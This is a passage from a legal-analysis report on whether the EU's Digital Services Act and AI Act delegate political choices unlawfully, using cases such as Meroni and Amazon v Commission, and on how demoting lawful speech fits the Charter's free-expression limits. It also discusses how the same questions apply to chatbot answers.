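In the 1950s, steelmakers in the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, were short of scrap iron, and imported scrap cost more than local scrap. To stop local prices from rising to the import price, the Community made all steel companies share the extra cost. Private-law agencies in Brussels ran the scheme and calculated how much each company owed. Two Italian companies named Meroni did not pay. The High Authority, the Community's executive, ordered them to pay, and they sued.

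*Meroni Behind the Scenes* (Patrin, 2021) examines the case files. Meroni complained that large Italian steelmakers dominated the agencies and that the levy hit smaller companies hardest. The High Authority replied that it adopted the agencies' figures and could add nothing to them. It later argued instead that the agencies only applied criteria already laid down in its own decision, but the judges mostly relied on the first version. If that version was right, a company that disputed its bill had no way to challenge it.

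The Court of Justice annulled the payment orders in June 1958. It held that the High Authority, whose own decisions companies could always challenge in court, could not give the agencies more freedom than it had itself. The Court also held that an institution may delegate only "clearly defined executive powers", whose use a court can check against objective criteria. Wide discretion, by contrast, "replaces the choices of the delegator by the choices of the delegate" (quoted in Patrin 2021). Simoncini (2025) adds that the delegating institution must keep full supervision.

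Neither the parties nor the advocate general advising the Court had proposed this general limit on discretion. Patrin concludes that the case was mainly about giving companies a way to defend their rights. On that reading, the DSA compares well with the scrap scheme, because a platform can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. But later judges and scholars have treated the limit as a separate rule.

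### Essential elements and the sea-border rules

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU now contains part of this rule. A law may empower the Commission to supplement or amend its "non-essential elements" through general rules, known as delegated acts. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power and settle the essential elements itself. Parliament and the Council can reserve the right to block a delegated act or take the power back. They reserved both rights over the Commission's power to change the AI Act's computation threshold.

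The leading case on what counts as essential is *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10), about the Schengen Borders Code. The code allowed additional measures on border surveillance, but only on non-essential elements. In April 2010, the Council used this power to adopt rules for sea operations coordinated by the EU's border agency, Frontex. If guards had reasonable grounds to suspect that a ship was carrying people who wanted to avoid border checks, they could search and seize it, apprehend those on board and take them to a country outside the EU. The Council's decision also covered rescues at sea and where to land the people rescued. Parliament had not used its veto, but it challenged the decision in court, arguing that such rules required a law.

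The Court annulled the whole decision in September 2012. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012) gives two main reasons. First, deciding what guards may do means weighing conflicting interests, and the rules could order, permit or forbid the use of force depending on the outcome. Second, the powers could interfere with people's fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved. Under the code, guards should catch people who cross the border illegally, but it did not specify what guards could do to them afterwards.

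The Court said that the choice of which elements of a law are essential must rest on objective factors that judges can review, taking account of the field in question. It rejected the Council's argument that the legislature can make that choice itself. Parliament and the Council therefore cannot defend a vague law simply by saying they left it vague on purpose.

The Court also struck down the rescue rules. They were labelled "non-binding guidelines", but they were binding in practice because the plan for each operation had to include them. The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors are different because a platform may choose another measure that works just as well. But if the Commission treated every departure from them as a breach, a court might find that they were binding too.

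The Court left the sea-border rules in force until new ones replaced them, and Parliament and the Council passed a regulation on the subject in 2014. A successful challenge to the systemic-risk duties would not necessarily leave a gap in the law either.

### Dyson and the empty vacuum cleaner

Even a technical test method can contradict a political choice. An EU directive required energy labels to show consumers how much energy a product consumes "during use". In its detailed rules for vacuum cleaners, the Commission prescribed a test with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, objected that the test did not measure how performance changes as a cleaner fills with dust.

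In *Dyson v Commission* (C-44/16 P, 2017), the Court of Justice held that energy consumption during use was an essential element of the directive. The Commission therefore had to choose the scientifically valid test closest to real conditions. The case returned to the General Court, which annulled the labelling rules in 2018.

In *Dyson*, the legislature had made a choice and the Commission had departed from it. Palumbo's complaint about systemic risk is almost the opposite, that the legislature chose too little. But *Dyson* still restricts how the Commission can apply the DSA. If the Commission told platforms to measure harm to minors by counting the complaints they receive, the method would miss much of the harm that Article 34 requires them to assess, because teenagers who watch harmful videos until 3 a.m. rarely complain. The AI Act's negotiators relied on the same line of cases when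 they objected to the narrowed list of risks in the Code of Practice.

### Short Selling and the limits of discretion

A short seller sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back more cheaply before returning them. After the financial crisis, Parliament and the Council allowed an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), to restrict or ban short selling in an emergency. The United Kingdom asked the Court of Justice to annul this power. According to Solicitors Journal's *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*, the UK relied on *Meroni* and on *Romano*, a 1981 judgment against giving agencies legislative power.

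The Court rejected the challenge in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (C-270/12, 2014), usually called *Short Selling*. *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014) explains that the Court first distinguished the case from *Meroni* because the Brussels agencies in *Meroni* were private-law bodies, whereas the EU legislature had created ESMA.

The law also set tight limits on ESMA's power. The agency could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or financial stability that national authorities had not dealt with adequately. It had to consider whether a ban would make markets less efficient, consult the body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, and review the ban at least every three months.

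ESMA still had to judge how grave a threat was and whether a ban was worth its cost to investors. A public body may therefore weigh interests if the law sets out when it can act and what it must consider, and a court can check the result. This allows more discretion than a literal reading of *Meroni*, which seems to rule out almost all of it. Patrin reports that even before the ESMA judgment, some scholars wanted to reserve only basic choices to the legislature, because EU agencies already had more power than a strict reading allowed.

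### Pfizer and the acceptable level of risk

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99, 2002) concerns a different boundary, between experts and politicians. In 1998 the Council banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster, because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had pressed for action. Pfizer, the only producer, sued to overturn the ban and lost.

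The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) held that scientists estimate how likely and how serious a harm is, and the EU institutions then decide what level of risk is unacceptable for society. The institutions may act before the science is conclusive, but they cannot rely on pure conjecture or demand zero risk. They may also reject the experts' conclusion, but they must give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The court explained that the experts have scientific authority but neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility.

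This division is close to Jeffrey's proposal that scientists report probabilities and leave decisions to others. Food-safety law now separates the same tasks. The division is hard to reconcile with an AI developer writing its own acceptance criteria. The developer's staff have no more political responsibility than the feed scientists had, and their employer profits if the model goes on sale.

But *Pfizer* does not show that Parliament has to set the acceptable level of risk. The judges treated the Commission as politically legitimate because Parliament controls it, and the Council imposed the ban under an existing directive. The judgment therefore supports a larger role for the Commission at least as much as one for the legislature. It also concerned a public authority's ban on a product, so anyone applying it to a company's own criteria would first have to show that the company exercises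 public authority when it writes them.

### Palumbo's argument

Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, applies the case law on delegation to systemic risk. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. To comply with the two laws, companies must decide what contested interests such as civic discourse mean, and balance them against other interests, including fundamental rights. The Commission does the same when it reviews their decisions.
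2. These decisions are political choices as the Court of Justice defines them.
3. Only the legislature may make political choices, and it may not delegate them to any public or private body.
4. By requiring companies to protect these interests without defining them, the legislature has delegated the choices.
5. The systemic-risk regime therefore goes beyond the delegation that the Treaties allow.

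Palumbo gives three reasons for calling the decisions political. First, courts have no objective criteria for checking them, as with a definition of healthy civic discourse. Second, the decisions determine what the two laws achieve. The regime would look quite different, for example, if companies counted sustainability as an interest to protect. Third, companies might restrict fundamental rights to reduce a risk, and only the legislature can authorise serious restrictions.

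He asks only what EU law permits, not whether elected bodies would decide better, though he mentions that legislation may adapt too slowly and that politicians may be biased. He would keep systemic-risk management but return certain choices to the legislature. He acknowledges that the Court has never applied these principles to risk-based regulation, so he has had to draw them from quite different cases.

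### Are the choices political?

Companies do have to define and balance contested interests, as the disputes over TikTok and Pornhub show. How much they have to decide varies between risks, however. Applied to two of the DSA's risks, the tests in the case law give different answers:

| Test | Illegal products on a marketplace | Lawful falsehoods about an election |
|---|---|---|
| Has the legislature set the standard? | yes, in product safety law | no, it only names the interest |
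| Does someone have to weigh conflicting interests? | to a limited extent, in deciding how much checking is enough | yes, accuracy against open debate |
| Does the measure restrict fundamental rights? | mainly the sellers' freedom to trade | users' freedom of expression |
| Can a court review the decision by objective criteria? | largely | only in part |

The Commission's fine against Temu mainly corrected factual errors, so it would be defensible under almost any version of Palumbo's argument. An order to demote lawful posts about an election would be much harder to defend.

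Weighing interests can't by itself make a choice political, because public authorities do it every day. A competition authority reviewing a merger may have to compare higher prices with savings from a more efficient company, and it does so without a vote in Parliament. The Court also upheld ESMA's power, which involved weighing interests. The sea-border judgment concerned general rules for all operations of a certain kind, whereas a Commission decision against TikTok is addressed to one company. But if the Commission ordered every large video platform to abandon infinite scroll, its separate decisions would together amount to a general rule on how Europeans can watch videos.

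The seriousness of the restriction also matters, and the Court has not said how serious an interference must be before only the legislature can authorise it. Demoting a post makes it harder to find, which is less serious than depriving someone of their liberty, as border guards can. Palumbo replies that removing lawful content is already serious, and that systematic moderation can deter many more people from speaking. His reply is convincing for large-scale removals but less so for mild measures such as labels, and a screen-time reminder probably restricts nobody's rights.

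### Is there a delegation at all?

The agencies in *Meroni* decided how much money other companies owed, a public power that a private body has only if the state grants it. A platform that changes its own recommender system does not seem to be exercising public power. It could demote lawful videos about extreme fasting before the DSA existed, and most people would have called that an editorial decision. Similarly, an employer does not exercise public power when it reduces accidents in its factory because the law requires it to.

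The General Court described the DSA in similar terms in the Amazon case, discussed below, when it said that the duties on very large platforms interfere with their freedom to conduct a business. On this view, the law limits a freedom that companies already have rather than giving them a new power.

Palumbo has two replies. *Meroni* involved private bodies, so being private does not exempt companies from the rule. And a platform's mitigation measures govern what users can say and see as well as the platform's own conduct. He admits that no provision of the Treaties expressly forbids delegating tasks to private actors, but thinks the prohibition follows from the principle that political choices belong to the legislature.

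The reply about *Meroni* is correct, but it does not show that the platform received any power from the state. The reply about users is better, because the law can change who is responsible for a restriction. Suppose the platform demotes the fasting videos only because the Commission threatens a fine. Users see the same feed as if the platform had chosen to demote them itself, but a public authority is now responsible for the restriction.

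This suggests that Palumbo's argument is directed more at the Commission than at the companies. A platform that freely chooses a measure mainly uses a power it already had, whereas the Commission, when it rejects that choice and demands another, exercises public power under a law that may give it little guidance. The case law still does not fit perfectly, because Article 290 covers general rules that supplement or amend a law, while the Commission's decisions against individual companies apply an existing law. Palumbo has to show that parts of the DSA are so open that the Commission makes the rule when applying them.

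The argument is weaker for AI models. Palumbo notes that they are not forums where users meet, so their providers do not govern what people say to one another in the same way. But he also compares some of them to search engines, because they help determine what information people find. That comparison has become stronger since the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

### Has the legislature already chosen?

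A defender of the two laws can answer that Parliament and the Council made the political choices when they wrote the legislation. They decided which companies have duties and which interests deserve protection. In the DSA, they also listed eleven kinds of mitigation measure and required proportionality and regard for fundamental rights. On this view, others only have to apply the laws, as with any legislation.

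Palumbo regards this as the main objection and rejects it. The people who assess a risk also decide how grave it is, and a graver risk justifies a harsher measure. A company could demote disinformation, label it or do nothing, and defend any of these as proportionate. In the earlier election example, a company could defend either setting, because proportionality excludes only extreme weights.

The Borders Code had a definite aim, to catch people crossing illegally, but did not set out what guards could do. The DSA, by contrast, lists many possible measures but does not define its aim for civic discourse or specify when a threat to that discourse is serious enough to justify restricting speech. The rules on ESMA were clearer on both points, since they described the emergency as well as the permitted response.

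Palumbo's reply therefore holds for civic discourse and for "society as a whole". It holds less well for minors, because the legislature singled out their protection and named age verification as a possible measure. It fails for illegal content, where other laws already define what is illegal.

### Other open-ended duties

If vague duties to balance interests are unlawful, much of EU law could be unlawful too. Under data protection law, a company may process personal data for its "legitimate interests" unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh them, and the company makes the first assessment itself. Audiovisual law requires video-sharing platforms to take appropriate measures against videos that may harm children's development. Palumbo himself points out that the Court of Justice has accepted open wording in such fields so that the law can keep up with events.

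Palumbo distinguishes these laws by the interests they protect. A court can say what privacy requires, but politicians have usually decided what values such as civic discourse mean. He also finds it unusual that the EU's executive directly supervises how companies manage risks to interests that are hard to quantify.

This distinction works for only some of the interests. Public health and public security may be politically contested, but member states have long relied on both to restrict free movement within the EU, and the courts have worked out when they may do so. Judges could define civic discourse in the same way, case by case, but that would take years, and in the meantime companies and the Commission would mostly decide what the term means.

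A narrower argument survives these objections. The regime is most open to challenge where the protected interest has no settled legal meaning, the measure seriously restricts the rights of people other than the provider, and the Commission effectively requires it. An order to suppress lawful political content could meet all three conditions. It would be even more open to challenge because the Charter separately requires that limits on rights be provided for by law.

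Even if a court accepted the narrower argument, it would not have to strike down Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. EU courts prefer to interpret a law as compatible with the Treaties where its wording allows. They could hold that the Commission may fault a company's evidence and demand better safeguards, but may not require restrictions that the legislature has not authorised clearly enough.

### What the General Court decided in Amazon

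The Commission designated Amazon's online shop as a very large platform in April 2023. Amazon did not dispute that it had enough users to qualify, but argued in *Amazon v Commission* (T-367/23) that Article 33(1) of the DSA, which sets the threshold, was unlawful. The General Court dismissed its action on 19 November 2025.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *DSA* (2025) summarises the five groups of rights Amazon relied on: freedom to conduct a business, property, equality, freedom of expression and information, and private life together with confidentiality. The Court accepted that the DSA's duties interfere with some of these rights but found the interference justified. On property, it said the duties are mainly administrative burdens and do not take the platform away from its owner. None of Amazon's five pleas concerned delegation.

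The Court also had to consider what "systemic" means. Amazon said that marketplaces, unlike banks, are independent of one another, so the failure of one cannot spread to the others. *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act* (Stanescu, 2026) explains that the Court considered this irrelevant. The DSA is concerned with risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, and an independent marketplace can create such risks.

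This supports Palumbo's view that a risk is systemic because of what it endangers. It does not settle whether risks to rights should be read as individual or structural, because both kinds of harm can affect a large part of the population. Stanescu adds that the Court did not explicitly decide whether Article 34's list of risks is complete, although the DSA Observatory infers from some passages that it is. The Observatory also thinks the judgment gives systemic risk a meaning under the DSA that is independent of banking law, while Stanescu maintains that the DSA still resembles financial supervision in its preventive approach and its heavier duties for the largest companies.

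The Court's light review of the legislature is most relevant to Palumbo's argument. Parliament and the Council have broad discretion over political, economic and social choices, and judges will intervene only if a measure is "manifestly inappropriate". Defenders of the DSA can say that this discretion includes the freedom to choose a flexible regime. But the Court defers because the legislature made the choice, and Palumbo can reply that it has not granted the same freedom to a company or to the Commission.

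One of the duties at issue is the DSA's requirement that very large platforms offer a recommender system that does not rely on profiling users. The Court held that the legislature could weigh Amazon's commercial expression against consumer protection in this way. Because the law itself sets out what platforms must do, voters can see the balance in the text and hold Parliament and the Council responsible for it. No comparable provision specifies how far a platform should demote lawful falsehoods.

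### Stripchat and the pending cases

Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA* reports that the General Court accepted the Commission's method for estimating Stripchat's users in its judgment of 14 October 2026 (T-134/24). The site's owner, Technius, had counted 31.8 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission estimated about 62 million and accused Technius of lowering its figure by excluding people who quickly left the site. The Commission had already withdrawn Stripchat's designation in 2025, so the Court ruled on whether the original decision had been lawful.

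Technius also challenged the designation rules themselves. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists the issues in the judgment, including legal certainty, equal treatment, the duty to give reasons and the right to be heard, but does not list delegation. A plea about legal certainty concerns whether a company can tell what the rule requires, which is a separate question from whether the right institution made the rule.

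Parliament and the Council both intervened on the Commission's side, as did Germany and the free-expression organisation Article 19. Parliament had sued to defend its own powers in the sea-border case, but it has defended the DSA in both the Amazon and Stripchat cases. The institution with the most obvious reason to complain has therefore supported the law so far. Its support does not make the delegation lawful, because the Court decides for itself which elements are essential.

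The court rulings closest to the question of delegation concern the annual fee that very large platforms pay the Commission for supervising them. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the General Court held that the Commission should have set the calculation method in a delegated act, according to Eunews. Parliament and the Council could then have objected to it. But the Court relied on the DSA's rules about which instrument to use. It did not say that the method was a political choice or that the legislature had delegated too much.

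Besides the appeals by Amazon and Zalando, Peers lists a cross-appeal by the Commission in the Amazon case and pending challenges by Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos to their designations. Technius has also challenged its supervisory fee, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Technius filed lawsuit seeking annulment of decision imposing supervisory fees to Stripchat*. None of these cases is known to raise Palumbo's argument. The appeals are unlikely to introduce it, because they are limited to points of law and a company normally cannot add a new plea at that stage.

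A challenge to a fine would give the courts a better opportunity to rule on the delegation argument, since a company can then argue that the provision it broke is itself unlawful. AliExpress plans to appeal its fine, but its case is about illegal products, where the delegation argument is weakest. TikTok could make a stronger case if the Commission fines it over infinite scroll, because no law specifies how engaging a video feed may be. The Commission has not made a final decision in that case, so a judgment is probably years away.

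## Whether reducing systemic risk may mean restricting lawful speech

When a platform removes terrorist propaganda, it enforces a law. When it demotes a false but lawful story about a candidate to protect civic discourse, the company rather than a parliament has decided that fewer voters should see the story, perhaps under pressure from the Commission. No law forbids such "lawful but harmful" content, but people think it damages a protected interest. Apart from whether legislatures should delegate such decisions, demoting this content raises a separate question under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which limits how public authorities may restrict speech.

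### The Charter's conditions

Article 11 of the Charter protects the freedom to express opinions and to receive and pass on information. Under Article 52(1), public authorities may limit this freedom only if the limit:

- is provided for by law;
- respects the essence of the right;
- genuinely serves an objective of general interest or protects other people's rights;
- is necessary and proportionate.

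Suppose a week before an election, a post falsely claims that a candidate plans to abolish state pensions. The post is legal, but the platform demotes it, so 10,000 people see it instead of 100,000.

The Charter binds the EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It does not directly bind a company that demotes a post on its own initiative. Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Human Rights for Platform Governance* that the demotion becomes a public restriction when the company does it to meet a legal duty. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly about copyright in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19, 2022). Platforms had to check uploads in advance to avoid liability, and the Court attributed the resulting limit on expression to the legislature that had created the liability.

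If the demotion counts as a public restriction, the hardest requirement to meet is that it be provided for by law. Del Campo and her co-authors rely on the European Court of Human Rights, which requires the law to be precise enough for people to foresee its consequences and to limit the discretion of those who apply it. They conclude that Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA fail this requirement. The person who wrote the pension post cannot tell from the words "negative effects on civic discourse" whether the platform has to demote it.

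The Court of Justice was more lenient in the Polish case, accepting that a law may use open wording and let platforms choose their own methods. But copyright law already defined the unlawful content, and the directive barred platforms from blocking lawful uploads. The DSA does not similarly define which lawful falsehoods should reach fewer people. A court could accept the DSA's open wording in general and still hold that it does not clearly authorise this demotion.

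The demotion probably respects the essence of the right, because the author can still publish the post and others can still find it. A rule that kept every post about pensions out of all feeds until polling day would be much harder to defend. Fair elections are also an objective of general interest, though the platform or the Commission would need evidence that the demotion helps protect them.

Proportionality depends partly on the alternatives. Suppose that one in five people who see the post believe it. Without any measure, it reaches 100,000 people and misleads 20,000. Demotion cuts the audience to 10,000 and the number misled to 2,000. A label linking to the candidate's real programme would leave the audience at 100,000 but reduce the share who believe the post to 8%, or 8,000 people. The label restricts speech less but is also less effective, so the necessity requirement does not automatically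 rule out demotion. Someone still has to decide whether preventing another 6,000 people from being misled justifies hiding the post from 90,000, most of whom would not have believed it.

Del Campo and colleagues point out that Article 35 does not specify whether to judge a measure against the size of the risk or the severity of its restriction on speech. They would judge it by the restriction and require platforms to explain why their measures restrict speech less than the alternatives.

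### Husovec's red line

In *The Digital Services Act's red line*, Husovec (2024) argues that the Commission can stay within the law if it reads its powers narrowly. He accepts that platforms must assess risks from lawful content. Under Recital 84, they should consider information that "is not illegal, but contributes to the systemic risks", including disinformation. But he thinks the duty to mitigate risks is narrower than the duty to assess them and does not let the Commission tell platforms which lawful expression to ban or suppress.

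His main reason is the division of powers. Parliaments decide which content is illegal, and regulators carry out those decisions. If the Commission invented content rules for the largest platforms, it would be acting as a legislature and taking over a power that the member states did not give up when they agreed to the DSA. Even if a restriction were proportionate, the wrong institution would have imposed it.

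The measures the Commission may demand depend on whether the content is illegal. Against illegal content, it can require removal, targeted demotion or even overall quotas, as long as platforms do not have to monitor everything their users post. If a risk comes partly from lawful content, the Commission must either isolate the illegal part or demand only content-neutral measures, which apply regardless of what a post says. Husovec's examples are more control for users, limits on unusually active accounts and "circuit breakers", which slow down posts that are spreading very fast.

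Husovec applies the same limit in a crisis, when the DSA lets the Commission act faster but not more harshly. Companies remain free to restrict lawful content under their own terms of service. If neutral measures fail, he would leave the next step to legislatures, which can use the evidence gathered under the DSA. They may decide against restrictions, as the UK did when it dropped similar duties on lawful content for adults.

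The list of measures in Article 35 gives him some support. It mentions removal in connection with notices of illegal content, and it includes marking deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) so that users can recognise them. This suggests that the legislature could name a measure for particular lawful content when it wanted one. But the list also includes changes to recommender systems, without specifying whether these may target lawful posts.

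### The broader reading

Del Campo and her co-authors agree that the Commission may not demand that platforms suppress lawful speech, but they think the DSA already pushes platforms to do so. Most speech that could harm civic discourse or public health is lawful, so they find it hard to see how a platform could comply with Articles 34 and 35 without acting on some of it.

The penalties add to this pressure. A platform that does too little risks a heavy fine, but in mid-2025 the authors knew of no enforcement action against a platform for removing too much. A cautious company would therefore restrict more than the law requires. The authors do not expect auditors to prevent this, because auditors need expertise in risk management but do not need it in human rights. Auditors must also assess proportionality, but the audit rules give no indicators for it.

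*The Regulation of Disinformation Under the Digital Services Act* points out that the DSA can also protect users' freedom of expression when platforms remove content they class as disinformation. The Commission has since secured commitments from Meta that make it easier to challenge moderation decisions. This partly answers the complaint that officials care only about harmful posts that stay up. But an appeal is most useful to someone whose post the platform misjudged. If the platform's own rules allow it to demote false claims, whoever wrote the pension post will probably lose.

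Del Campo and colleagues also doubt that content-neutral measures are always acceptable. A city may replace car lanes with cycle lanes to discourage driving, because nobody has a fundamental right to a fast commute by car. But people have a right to speak and to receive information, so the state needs much better reasons to make a company design its service in a way that discourages either.

Palumbo adds that it may be difficult to design measures against disinformation that affect all content equally. Suppose a circuit breaker pauses sharing of a post for an hour whenever more than 1,000 people share it within ten minutes. In one week it pauses 2,000 posts, of which 15% are false, compared with 1% of all posts on the platform. Officials may like the measure for that reason. But it also pauses 1,700 posts that are not false, perhaps including breaking news and calls to join a demonstration,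 and may affect a protest movement more than a governing party.

Husovec's distinction is still useful when applied to what officials would have to check. They can enforce the circuit breaker just by counting how often people share posts, but to enforce a duty to demote election falsehoods, they have to decide which posts are false or rely on someone else who does.

Fact-checking is harder to classify. Husovec treats it and labelling as content-neutral, although a fact-checker has to judge what a post claims. These measures may be easier to justify because they add information without changing who sees the post, but that does not make them content-neutral. Whether Article 35 obliges platforms to restrict lawful content remains disputed, and Palumbo notes that no European court has confirmed that it does.

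### Misinformation measures in practice

Companies restrict lawful falsehoods whether or not the DSA requires it. In its 2024 report on Facebook, Meta listed restrictions on lawful misinformation among its mitigation measures. Under its policy at the time, Meta showed posts to fewer people if independent fact-checkers had rated them false, and removed some false claims, such as those likely to contribute to imminent violence or interfere with voting. Meta had worked with fact-checkers since 2016, six years before the DSA, so the report does not show that the law caused these restrictions.

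In January 2025, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States but kept it in Europe for the time being. If Meta ended the European programme too, then on Husovec's reading the Commission could ask what other measures would reduce the risk to elections, but it could not order Meta to resume demoting false posts. On the broader reading, Meta might have to keep restricting some of those posts.

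The companies' reports have since shifted focus. Scott and Jahangir trace four topics through the 2026 reports of 12 services, including Facebook and Instagram: the guidelines on minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. Misinformation is not a separate topic in their comparison, though it may come up under generative AI.

The Commission's March 2024 guidelines on elections are hard to reconcile with Husovec's reading. They recommend that platforms reduce the prominence of election disinformation, such as posts that fact-checkers have found to be false. Del Campo and her co-authors object that the guidelines call for action on disinformation and on extremist and radicalising content, whether or not it is lawful.

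These guidelines are not binding, but a platform that departs from them must prove to the Commission that its own measures are "equally effective". The test is only how far a measure reduces the risk. In the pension example, the label would fail this test because the post would mislead 8,000 people instead of 2,000, even though the label hides nothing. A court applying Article 52(1) would also have to consider the 90,000 people who no longer see the demoted post.

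The EU's code of practice on disinformation raises a similar problem. It began as a voluntary agreement in 2018 and became an official code of conduct under the DSA in 2025. According to Del Campo and colleagues, its signatories promise to "defund" the spread of disinformation and keep advertising away from it, without distinguishing between lawful and unlawful falsehoods. A post that loses advertising money stays online, but a small news site that depends on it might have to close.

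Companies can refuse to sign, and X left the code in 2023. But auditors must check whether signatories keep their promises, and under recital 104 of the DSA, the Commission may take an unexplained refusal into account when it decides whether a company has broken the law. A year before the code's promotion, Husovec questioned whether such codes should include performance targets for lawful content, since the Commission could not enforce them under Article 35.

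### The American charge of censorship

US politicians have attacked the DSA as a censorship law. In July 2025, the House Judiciary Committee argued that the law leads companies to tighten their moderation rules worldwide, and so restricts what Americans can say. In December 2025, just before the Commission fined X, Vice-President JD Vance wrote that the rumoured fine was punishment for not censoring people.

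The Commission rejects the charge, replying that the DSA does not require platforms to remove lawful content and that companies make almost all moderation decisions under their own terms of service. Before the law was adopted, Commission vice-president Věra Jourová said in a speech that Husovec quotes that she did not want "a Ministry of Truth". The Commission's reply is fair on removal, but it does not address demotion or the loss of advertising money, which the election guidelines and the disinformation code encourage.

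The decision against X does not support Vance's claim. The Commission fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025, in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. A Japanese summary, 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *EUがXにDSA史上初の制裁金1億2000万ユーロを科した*, lists three grounds:

- X sold its blue "verified" badge without meaningfully checking who the buyer was, which could deceive users.
- Its public database of advertisements lacked information that researchers need to detect scams and propaganda.
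- It prevented researchers from using public data to study systemic risks in the EU.

None of these grounds required X to remove or demote a post. Better access for researchers could lead to more criticism of how X treats falsehoods, but it could equally reveal that X suppresses lawful opinions. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals to correct the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still challenging the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the case on X's side.

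Another part of the X investigation is closer to the American charge. According to Verfassungsblog's *Elon Musk, the Systemic Risk* (2025), by Julian Uhlenbusch, the Commission opened it in December 2023 because officials doubted that two of X's measures did enough to protect elections or counter harmful content such as hate speech. One was Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts. The other was a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Freedom of Reach", under which X makes some posts less visible instead of removing them. Uhlenbusch calls decisions about how to separate hate speech or disinformation from free expression "highly normative". If the Commission demands stricter treatment of lawful posts, it will cross Husovec's line. It has not announced a decision on this part of the case.

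The main cases so far concern the following kinds of content:

| Case | Content at issue | The Commission's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| X, fined in December 2025 | no particular content | lack of transparency |
| Temu and AliExpress, fined in 2026 | illegal products | poor risk assessment and, at AliExpress, poor mitigation |
| Facebook and Instagram, preliminary findings in December 2026 | scam advertisements | poor assessment and mitigation |
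| Pornography sites, preliminary findings in March 2026 | videos lawful for adults | access by children |
| TikTok, preliminary findings in November 2026 | lawful videos on sadness, isolation and body image | repeated recommendations |
| X, investigation since December 2023 | election-related content and hate speech, some of it lawful | weak safeguards |

The fines for poor risk management therefore concern products that legislatures had already banned. Temu must now carry out an action plan that the European Commission accepted in October 2026, and the five measures described in The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) all deal with illegal goods. To address Meta's scam advertisements, the Commission suggests measures such as verifying advertisers and exchanging warnings with banks, which target fraud rather than lawful opinions.

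Officials' statements and recommendations support the charge of censorship more than these decisions do. In August 2024, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, wrote to Elon Musk before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. He warned that the Commission was monitoring the risk that election-related debates and interviews could spread content inciting violence, hate and racism. The Commission distanced itself from the letter, which Breton had sent without its president's agreement. Del Campo and colleagues nevertheless see a problem beyond one commissioner's mistake, because the election guidelines also encourage platforms to act on lawful content.

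### TikTok as a test of neutrality

The rabbit-hole case against TikTok is the closest test so far of Husovec's distinction. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the harm in terms of subject matter: the feed can damage people's mental health if it keeps showing them videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called the case EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender system.

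The changes the Commission wants are mostly content-neutral. If TikTok stops using viewing time to choose videos and gives more weight to what users say they want, this will affect football clips as well as videos about loneliness, so no official has to decide which feelings people may express.

But the Commission will also have to check whether the changes work. If it counts how many sad videos a teenager sees in a row, TikTok could improve its result by demoting all sad videos, including people's accounts of recovering from depression. If it instead counts how many videos in a row are on the same topic, TikTok has to vary the feed but needs no special rule about sadness. The second measure would be less precise, since ten cooking videos probably do less harm than ten about extreme dieting, but it fits Husovec's reading better.

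### Lawful speech and AI answers

The same problem could arise for AI models. According to Verfassungsblog, a platform that includes a general-purpose model, as X does with its chatbot Grok, must assess the model's risks under the DSA. The designation of ChatGPT's search function extends these duties to a service that mainly provides answers rather than a feed of other people's posts.

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about a false rumour that a candidate plans to abolish state pensions. To reduce the risk to civic discourse, the developer could train the model to correct the rumour, describe both sides' claims or refuse to discuss candidates. A refusal avoids spreading the falsehood but also withholds accurate information. Users of a social network can still search for a demoted post, whereas a chatbot's user may have no sign that the developer trained the model to leave something out.

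The voter's right to receive information is at stake even if nobody treats the answer as the model's own speech. Websites the model could have cited also have an interest. Palumbo, who likens some models to search engines, cites the Council of Europe's view that search engines can violate publishers' and users' freedom of expression when they filter or remove results.

By analogy with Husovec's reading, the Commission could ask a developer to make its model show sources and indicate uncertainty on any subject, but could not prescribe what the model says about the effects of immigration. Requiring accuracy about polling dates is easier to justify, because the law sets them and an official source can confirm them. A developer can also reduce the risk of large-scale manipulation by stopping one customer from running thousands of fake accounts, without deciding which political opinions the model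 may help people express.

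## Arguments for and against decision by elected bodies

Even if the courts uphold the systemic-risk duties, it remains an open question whether companies and the Commission should make these value judgements. The arguments on each side concern fairness, self-interest, knowledge and the abuse of power, and several support a different conclusion from the one their supporters draw.

### An equal say

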